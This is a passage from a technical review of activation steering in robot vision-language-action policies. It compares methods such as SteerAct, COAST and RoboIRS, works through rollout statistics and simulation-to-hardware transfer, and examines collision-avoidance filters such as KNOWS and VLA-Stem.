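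Constant steering can disrupt a rollout that was going well. SteerAct therefore decides at each chunk whether to edit, based on one sparse autoencoder feature. It uses only how the feature's recent values rank against each other, so 2, 5, 3 becomes lowest, highest, middle. Three values can be ranked in six orders, and SteerAct counts how often each occurs among neighbouring values and among values two steps apart. These counts, together with measures of ties and of the variety of patterns, form a summary of 18 numbers.

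Before steering, SteerAct uses 24 recorded rollouts of the task to choose the feature whose patterns best separate successes from failures. During a new rollout, it edits that feature only if there is enough history to compare and the patterns are closer to those of the failures than to those of the successes. It then tries strengths from −10 to 10 and picks the one that should bring the patterns closest to those of the successes.

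SteerAct adds the edited value to the history, so the edit itself can make the history resemble a success, even if the hand is still missing the object. Steering might then stop too early.

Each row of the table shows average success over nine tasks. RoboTwin uses two-armed robots and DexJoCo uses robot hands with fingers, both in simulation. Fast-WAM is a world-action model.

| Model and benchmark | No steering | COAST, success only | SteerAct in the action expert | SteerAct in the backbone |
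|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 69.0% | 68.4% | 70.9% | 77.7% |
| π0.5, DexJoCo | 62.3% | 65.3% | 66.6% | 71.9% |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 69.3% | 69.6% | 77.1% | 78.6% |
| Fast-WAM, DexJoCo | 23.3% | 23.9% | 24.1% | 26.8% |

Applying SteerAct in the backbone raised the success rate in 34 of 36 combinations of task and model. The gains are smaller than those of COAST and RoboIRS, but the policies had already trained on 500 successful demonstrations per task, and each task's success rate comes from 200 new rollouts.

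SteerAct raised a physical robot's average success over three tasks from 31.1% to 52.2%. The robot folded cloth in 53.3% of 30 trials (up from 33.3%), transported a ping-pong ball in 63.3% (up from 40.0%) and pushed a cube with a shovel in 40.0% (up from 20.0%). SAE steering based on the work of Swann and colleagues averaged 40.0%, and the difference between it and SteerAct could be due to chance.

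These results fit poorly with the idea that the action expert is the main bottleneck. On the physical robot, SteerAct reached a 52.2% success rate when it edited the part of the model that processes images and words, but only 33.3% when it edited the action expert. The better place to edit may depend on the method, since RoboIRS succeeded with edits to the action expert.

Much of SteerAct's benefit seems to come from its timing. On eight tasks from the VLABench simulator, π0.5 succeeded in 23.6% of rollouts without steering and 36.1% with SteerAct. Removing both timing rules and steering all the time lowered success to 22.4%. Waiting for a fixed 10 or 20 decisions before steering gave only about 25%. The adjustable strength mattered less. On RoboTwin, a fixed strength with the same timing rules gave 75.8%, compared with 77.7% for the full method.

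SteerAct did not help with every task. Fast-WAM's success rate at clicking a mouse fell from 7% to 5%, and it never completed a two-handed version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It is unclear how Zhou and colleagues fitted the method to that puzzle, since they required at least two successful rollouts and the unsteered policy had none in 200 attempts.

### What the methods need in advance

| | COAST | RoboIRS | SteerAct |
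|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rollouts per task | 15 | Up to 10 successes and 10 failures | 24, with at least 2 of each outcome |
| Settings to choose for each task | Layer, aperture and strength | Strength and sign | The feature |
| Other preparation | None | Hand positions, to label failures | A sparse autoencoder trained on several tasks |
| When it steers | Throughout | In every chunk | When the patterns resemble failure |

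Besides the recordings, some methods need more rollouts to choose their settings. RoboIRS tries five strengths with 20 rollouts each, so choosing the strength takes 100 further rollouts, or 200 if the first sign does not work. COAST's full search covers up to 240 settings per task. A shortcut based on the conceptors reduces this to between 4 and 12 settings and keeps about 93% of the best result, but someone still has to run the steered robot with each one. SteerAct uses the same control settings for every task, so it takes less work to adapt once the autoencoder exists. WA-LQR needs matching clean and disturbed inputs instead of a record of successes and failures.

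A few hundred rollouts are easy to run in a simulator, but on a physical robot a person has to reset the scene each time, and some failures may break the object. All three methods also work best when the policy already succeeds sometimes, so they are better suited to improving an unreliable skill than to adding a missing one.

### Better choices or better grasps?

Only Lei and colleagues sort their results by type of failure. In seven tasks, the robot moved fairly accurately but mainly made wrong choices, such as taking the butter. Steering improved all seven, by an average of 24.9 points. In the other eight, the robot mainly moved imprecisely, for example letting the bowl slip from its fingers or getting its gripper stuck on a drawer handle. The average gain in these tasks was 19.1 points, but two tasks accounted for three quarters of the total gain and three did not improve.

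Steering therefore seems more reliable at correcting a choice during the approach than at correcting errors during contact. The labels may partly explain this. If a bowl slips and the empty gripper continues along the usual path, the hand stays within the region of the successful rollouts, and the classifier learns to classify those moments as successful. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be less effective when successful and failed rollouts have similar actions.

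The physical tasks show that steering can help a robot complete work that involves a lot of contact. Unplugging a connector requires a firm grip, and folding cloth or pushing a cube involves contact for much of the rollout. But the reported success rates do not show whether the robot handled the contact better or began it from a better position. The same is true of COAST's simulated tests, where π0.5's success at inserting a peg rose from 33% to between 47% and 67%.

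An experimenter could switch the steering off when the fingers are 2 cm from the object. If the robot still succeeded more often than it does without steering, the steering would have worked mainly by improving the approach. Switching the steering on only at that point would test whether it also improves the grasp.

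## How well can the physical outcome be predicted before the robot moves?

An engineer cannot use an average gain over many rollouts to predict what a steered arm will do with a mug in a single run. A prediction for that run could be about the observer's reading, the robot's command, the path of its hand or the final state of the mug. The evidence gets weaker in that order, because more physics and feedback come between the edit and the result.

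### Four kinds of prediction

Suppose a linear observer steers a robot to lift a mug no more than 10 cm. A prediction about the observer's reading is correct if the observer returns at most 0.10 m for the edited activation. Buurmeijer and colleagues' formula guarantees this before the arm moves, so testing the prediction can reveal little except a programming error.

A prediction about the command might be that, for a particular camera image, the edit lowers the vertical command by 2 mm, give or take 1 mm. An experimenter can check this offline, on images not used to fit the edit. Two existing tests come close: Buurmeijer and colleagues' offline comparison, and Häon and colleagues' speed test, in which the arm never executed the steered commands. But both groups describe how the commands responded without comparing them with a numerical forecast. A stricter test would fit the relation between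 the edit's strength and the command on half of the episodes and check it on the other half.

A prediction of the path would give the hand's height at several moments of a rollout in which the robot executes the steered commands. Researchers have run many such rollouts, but they usually predicted only a direction, which a random guess would get right half the time. For instance, they predicted that "low" neurons would lower the hand.

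In *VLA-Stem*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the executed path with a specific target path, although they did not edit activations. They bent one chunk of a VLA model's planned motion 15 to 20 cm left, right or up, and a second trained network then moved the simulated arm along it. The hand stayed closer to the bent path than to the original one in 88 of 90 rollouts. The robot stacked the cube in 58 of the 90 (64%), compared with 75% in ordinary rollouts. A prediction that the hand would stay closer to the bent path would therefore have been right far more often than a prediction that the robot would stack the cube.

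A prediction about the object has to specify its final state, such as a mug standing on the plate with its coffee undisturbed. It should also cover the other objects on the table. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) measured how far robots moved objects unrelated to the task in LIBERO rollouts without steering. π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of rollouts and Cosmos Policy in 98.0%, but π0.5 moved the other objects an average of 0.211 (presumably metres), compared with 0.011 for Cosmos Policy. A steering study that records only task success would miss a difference like this.

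The network's activity early in a rollout gives some information about how the rollout will end. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a part of π0.5's attention that usually falls on the object the robot is about to approach. They recorded it in 80 rollouts of long tasks, 44 of them successful, up to the first pick-up or the end of the first third of the rollout, whichever came earlier. In random pairs of one success and one failure, the success had denser attention on the target 89% of the time. For attention on the destination, the figure was 55%, close to chance.

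That signal comes from unsteered activations and becomes available only after the arm has begun to move. An edit might shift the attention without changing the outcome, so an engineer would have to retest the signal on steered rollouts.

Most of the evidence on the final states of steered robots consists of success rates. Buurmeijer and colleagues' 74% success rate for grasping the mug by its handle is a reasonable forecast for further rollouts under the same conditions, but it can't be used to predict which rollouts will fail. Hong and colleagues found that steering helped little where clean and disturbed activations overlapped. This finding allows only an even coarser forecast, of which models will respond to steering at all.

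### What the steering experiments measured

| Study | Steered quantity | Setting | Rollouts | Steered actions executed? | Task success measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues | Speed | Simulation | 100 per setting | Yes | Not reported |
| Häon and colleagues | Height | Robot | 10 per condition | Yes | Not reported |
| Häon and colleagues | Speed | Robot | 10 per condition | No | No |
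| CTRL-STEER | Height, speed | Simulation (LIBERO) | 800 per setting | Yes | Yes |
| Jin and colleagues | Height of a bowl | Simulation | 20 or 30 per edit | Yes | Yes |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | Height of a lift | Simulation | 100 per method | Yes | Yes |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | Grasp, object | Robot | 50 per method | Yes | Only picking up or handling |
| Perales Valdes and Garg | Object | Simulation | 20 per edit | Yes | Yes |
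| Grant and colleagues | Replay of another task | Robot | 26 per direction | Yes | Yes |
| COAST | Task success | Simulation, robot | 30 (as stated), 15 per task | Yes | Yes |
| RoboIRS | Task success | Simulation, robot | 150, 50 per task | Yes | Yes |
| SteerAct | Task success | Simulation, robot | 200, 30 per task | Yes | Yes |

The physical tests have between 10 and 50 rollouts per condition, which is normal for the field. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at about 20 to 40.

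### What a rollout count can show

If a robot succeeds in k of n rollouts, the observed rate is p = k/n, but the true rate may be higher or lower. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval to express this uncertainty:

limits = [p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. When Grant and colleagues replayed the toy task, the arm put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 rollouts, so p = 0.692. The formula gives (0.692 + 0.074 ± 0.192)/1.148, an interval of 50.0% to 83.5%.

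| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 92.9–100% |
| 26 of 26 | 100% | 87.1–100% |
| 18 of 26 | 69% | 50.0–83.5% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72–100% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49–94% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24–76% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 6–51% |

The interval for 50 of 50 includes error rates up to about 7%, compared with the one-sided limit of 6% given earlier. When every rollout succeeds, the lower limit on the success rate is n/(n + 3.84), where n is the number of rollouts, so it reaches 99% at about 380 rollouts.

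Ten rollouts per condition can show only large differences in success. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a split at least this uneven would arise by chance. Its p-value is 0.35 for 8 successes against 5, 0.07 for 8 against 3, and 0.02 for 8 against 2, so only the last falls below the usual limit of 0.05. The confidence intervals for 8 and 2 successes still overlap slightly, so overlapping intervals do not prove that two conditions are the same. *HAF-VLA* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, reports Wilson intervals beside its ten-rollout results and cautions against treating them as evidence of significant differences.

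Smaller effects take many more trials to detect. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that measuring one success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 physical rollouts. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy.

An experimenter can make better use of a robot's time by running the steered and unsteered policies from the same arrangement of objects, as Jin and colleagues did in simulation, and counting the pairs of runs in which only one succeeds. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that 57 matched pairs can reveal a 20-point difference in success rate, though the number depends on how often the two policies disagree. Sequential tests, which let an experimenter stop once the evidence is clear, reduce the number of trials by up to 32%, according to *Physical AI*.

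Ten rollouts can be quite informative about a continuous quantity such as height. If the hand peaked lower in all ten steered rollouts than in any of the ten unsteered ones, the probability of this happening by chance would be about 1 in 185,000. Häon and colleagues' height test could therefore detect a consistent change in the path much more easily than a change in task success. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops sequential tests for measures of this kind.

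All these calculations assume independent trials. *Physical AI* points out that trials may be correlated if they share a set-up or an operator, or if the robot runs continuously. If someone puts a mug in nearly the same place 50 times, 50 successes are good evidence that the robot will succeed there, but much weaker evidence that it will succeed elsewhere on the table.

### Random commands and selected settings

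π0 and π0.5 start every action chunk from random numbers, so the same image and the same edit can lead to different commands. Suppose that an edit raises a command by 1 mm, while the random numbers typically shift it by 3 mm in either direction. The difference between one steered and one unsteered command then has a typical error of 4.2 mm, which hides the effect. If both commands start from the same random numbers, most of this error may cancel.

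In a closed loop, a prediction matches the robot's behavior only until the steered chunk of actions has changed the scene. A forecast for a whole rollout should therefore be a range, such as a peak height between 18 and 22 cm in nine out of ten runs.

Badithela and colleagues warn that stochastic policies also make it harder to compare a physical trial with its simulated copy. They used the same random seed in both and averaged 20 simulated runs from starting points within a 2 cm square around the physical starting point. Physical trials from the same start can still differ because small changes in lighting or object placement may affect the policy.

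Selecting a layer or strength can also make steering look better than it is, as it may have done for COAST. Testing the selected setting on new rollouts of the same task removes this bias but doesn't show how the edit will work on a different task. CTRL-STEER's learned controller, COAST and RoboIRS all used edits fitted task by task, so their success rates mostly describe tasks the edits were already fitted to. A fairer test of prediction would be to choose the layer, direction and strength on one group of tasks, publish the expected effect, and then run the robot on another group.

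### Do simulated results carry over to hardware?

Simulation could supply the missing rollouts if its results agreed with those of physical robots. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of real scenes from video and ran up to five policies on seven tasks, both in simulation and on physical robots. The correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged 0.911, where 1 is a perfect linear relation.

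The success rates themselves could differ widely between simulation and the physical robot. In the dish-stacking task, π0 and π0.5 succeeded in every physical rollout but in only 34% and 64% of simulated ones. In the rubbish-disposal task, π0 succeeded in 20% of physical rollouts and GR00T N1.6 in none, but both scored 0% in simulation. If each pair had been one policy with and without steering, the simulator would have shown a 30-point effect in dish stacking that was absent on the robot, and would have missed a 20-point effect on the robot in rubbish disposal. The correlation for each of these tasks is also based on only three policies, so it is not very informative.

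Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report an average correlation of 0.9 for their simulator, *PolaRiS*, helped by light fine-tuning of the policies on simulated data. Ranawaka and colleagues tested PolaRiS without this fine-tuning, and its average correlation was more than 0.59 below that of their own system. Because fine-tuning changes the policy's weights, a steering direction that works in the fine-tuned copy may not have the same effect in the policy that controls the robot.

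*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators with 1,115 physical rollouts of five VLA policies. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM, and light fine-tuning raised REALM's to 0.88. Each physical condition had only five rollouts, so the physical ranking is uncertain. The comparison leaves out LIBERO, which supplied most of the simulated evidence on steering.

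Predictions seem to match physical outcomes less well on tasks that need precision. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation was 0.96 for general manipulation but fell to 0.74 with three precision tasks included. *R2S-Eval* (2026) suggests a reason. When researchers replay recorded commands in a simulator, a small error in an object's starting position can change the moment of contact and make a successful motion fail.

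Simulation predicts individual trials less well than it ranks policies. Badithela and colleagues paired physical trials with simulated copies. For a version of π0 and objects placed at one of four starting positions, the correlation between paired scores was 0.59, but it fell to −0.05 when the hardest position was excluded. The simulator could apparently distinguish the hardest position from the easier ones, but it could not predict which objects would cause trouble at the easier ones. Predicting whether a steered hand will clear a particular mug requires simulated and physical results to agree at the level of individual objects.

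Simulation can match reality more often with a different kind of controller. *SIMPACT* (2025) tested action sequences planned by a vision-language model, and simulation and reality agreed on success or failure in 89% of cases. But in a task that involved pivoting an object, 15% of cases succeeded in simulation and failed on the robot. The 89% figure probably doesn't apply to VLA policies, because they choose new commands from each camera image.

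Learned video simulators, which generate the camera images that would follow a command, also seem better at comparing success rates than at predicting their exact values. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a simulator whose predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the policies' actual success across different kinds of unfamiliar conditions, but were too low.

### Which steering effects appear in both settings?

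None of these comparisons involved steered policies, so the best evidence on transfer is whether steering has similar effects in simulation and on hardware. Value vectors reduced motion height on the physical UR5 arm and kept lifts low in the LIBERO simulator. Linear observers changed the grasp of a wine bottle in simulation and of a mug on DROID hardware. Activation replay made both simulated and physical arms follow another task. COAST, RoboIRS and SteerAct each reported higher task success in both settings, though the size of COAST's gain is in doubt for the reasons already described.

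Only simulation results support other effects, such as lifting an object higher, changing the speed of executed motion, using feedback to control height or speed, and redirecting the robot by editing the goal word. Buurmeijer and colleagues tested the observer's effect on the choice between two objects on hardware but not in simulation.

A similar effect in simulation and on the physical robot does not show that simulation predicted the physical result, because Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted new observers to rollouts of the physical robot and used different objects. To test transfer directly, an experimenter could fit a direction in a simulated copy of a scene, use it unchanged on the robot, and compare the changes in height or grasp in the two settings.

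### Checking the command before the arm moves

An engineer can limit some physical consequences of an edit without predicting what it will do. A filter placed after the network changes the steered command if the next movement would be unsafe. The simplest filter clips the command. A control-barrier-function filter can also account for obstacles if it has their positions.

Let h be the gap between the hand and a glass. The filter requires that

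h(t+1) ≥ (1 − γ) h(t)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the gap may shrink. With a gap of 50 mm and γ = 0.2, the next gap must be at least 40 mm. If the steered command would move the hand 15 mm towards the glass and 5 mm sideways along its surface, the filter reduces the first part to 10 mm and keeps the second. On the following step, the hand may approach by at most 8 mm, so it slows down as it gets closer.

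Park and colleagues built such a filter, called KNOWS, for π0.5. It represents the hand and each obstacle as ellipsoids and calculates the gap as

h = n · (c_R − c_O) − √(nᵀQ_R n) − √(nᵀQ_O n)

The vectors c_R and c_O are the centres of the hand and the obstacle, the matrices Q_R and Q_O describe their shapes, and n is a unit vector pointing from the obstacle towards the hand. The two square roots, which are subtracted, give how far each ellipsoid extends along n. If the centres are 120 mm apart and the ellipsoids extend 40 and 30 mm, the gap is 50 mm. From the commands that satisfy the condition for every obstacle, the filter then picks the one with the smallest weighted squared change in movement and rotation. If there is no such command, it stops the arm.

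The robot has to touch the object it is supposed to pick up, so the filter must not treat that object as an obstacle. KNOWS identifies the target from the same part of π0.5's attention that gave an early sign of success. At every step, it takes the object that receives the densest attention as the target and treats the others as obstacles. If no object's attention is clearly the densest, it treats them all as obstacles.

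Park and colleagues tested the filter only in simulation, on LIBERO scenes with added obstacles. The comparison filter used exact simulator data to locate the obstacle once, at the start. The results in the table are averages over four task suites.

| Obstacle | Filter | Rollouts with a collision | Task completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, near the target | None | 88% | 12% |
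| | Located once | 18% | 63% |
| | KNOWS | 24% | 60% |
| Fixed, in the path | None | 77% | 20% |
| | Located once | 24% | 56% |
| | KNOWS | 31% | 54% |
| Moving | None | 76% | 21% |
| | Located once | 71% | 26% |
| | KNOWS | 27% | 56% |

When obstacles were fixed, locating them once worked about as well as KNOWS or slightly better. When obstacles moved, KNOWS had a collision rate 44 percentage points lower than locating them once. Without any filter, the robot completed 69% of the rollouts with a moving obstacle but only 21% without a collision, so measuring only task success would have missed most of the collisions.

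KNOWS still allowed a collision in about a quarter of rollouts. It protects only the hand, so the elbow or upper arm can hit something. Errors in locating objects also cause collisions. Park and colleagues describe their gap formula as a practical safety margin, not a formal guarantee. The filter takes 49 milliseconds per step, just under the 50 available at 20 commands a second.

### Why avoiding a collision may not save the task

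Zou and colleagues tested a barrier filter, given exact obstacle positions, on three other simulated tasks with fixed and moving obstacles. Averaged over the six combinations of task and obstacle type, the robot collided in 74% of rollouts with π0.5 alone and 29% with the filter. With the filter, it completed the task without a collision in only 24% of rollouts, and in almost half it avoided every collision but failed the task.

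In the inspected failures, small corrections near the object often disrupted the grasp. Large detours took the arm into unfamiliar states where π0.5 had difficulty continuing. Collisions with moving obstacles fell partly because some rollouts failed before the robot reached the obstacle.

The paper's own method, VLA-Stem, replaces the filter with a small network trained by reinforcement learning. The network receives π0.5's planned chunk as a reference path, along with the arm's joint positions and the obstacles' positions and sizes. It can take a detour or wait for an obstacle to pass. Training rewards it for staying near the planned path but doesn't require it to keep the original timing. With VLA-Stem, the robot completed the task without a collision in 53% of rollouts and collided in 21%.

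On a UR7e arm, with 15 trials per task and obstacle type, VLA-Stem reduced collision rates from 73–100% to 20–40% and raised success rates from 0–20% to 47–60%. The network was trained only in simulation, so these results are encouraging evidence of transfer to a real robot. However, its inputs are positions and sizes, not camera images, so it avoids much of the visual difference between simulation and reality that a steered VLA policy would face. With 15 trials, the confidence interval for a 60% success rate is 36% to 80%.

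Neither team combined its method with activation steering. A constant steering push towards a shelf could bring a filtered arm almost to a standstill in front of it, because the edit would produce the same movement command at every step and the filter would cancel most of it. VLA-Stem takes its reference from the policy, so it would follow a wrong plan about as closely as a right one.

Barrier filters of this kind also leave the gripper command unchanged, so they cannot close the fingers around a mug that the robot has missed. If steering makes the robot reach for the metal fork instead of the banana, it can pick up the fork without breaking any distance rule. KNOWS might not even apply such a rule to the fork, because it exempts whichever object the policy attends to most, and a steering edit that changes the robot's choice would probably shift that attention too.
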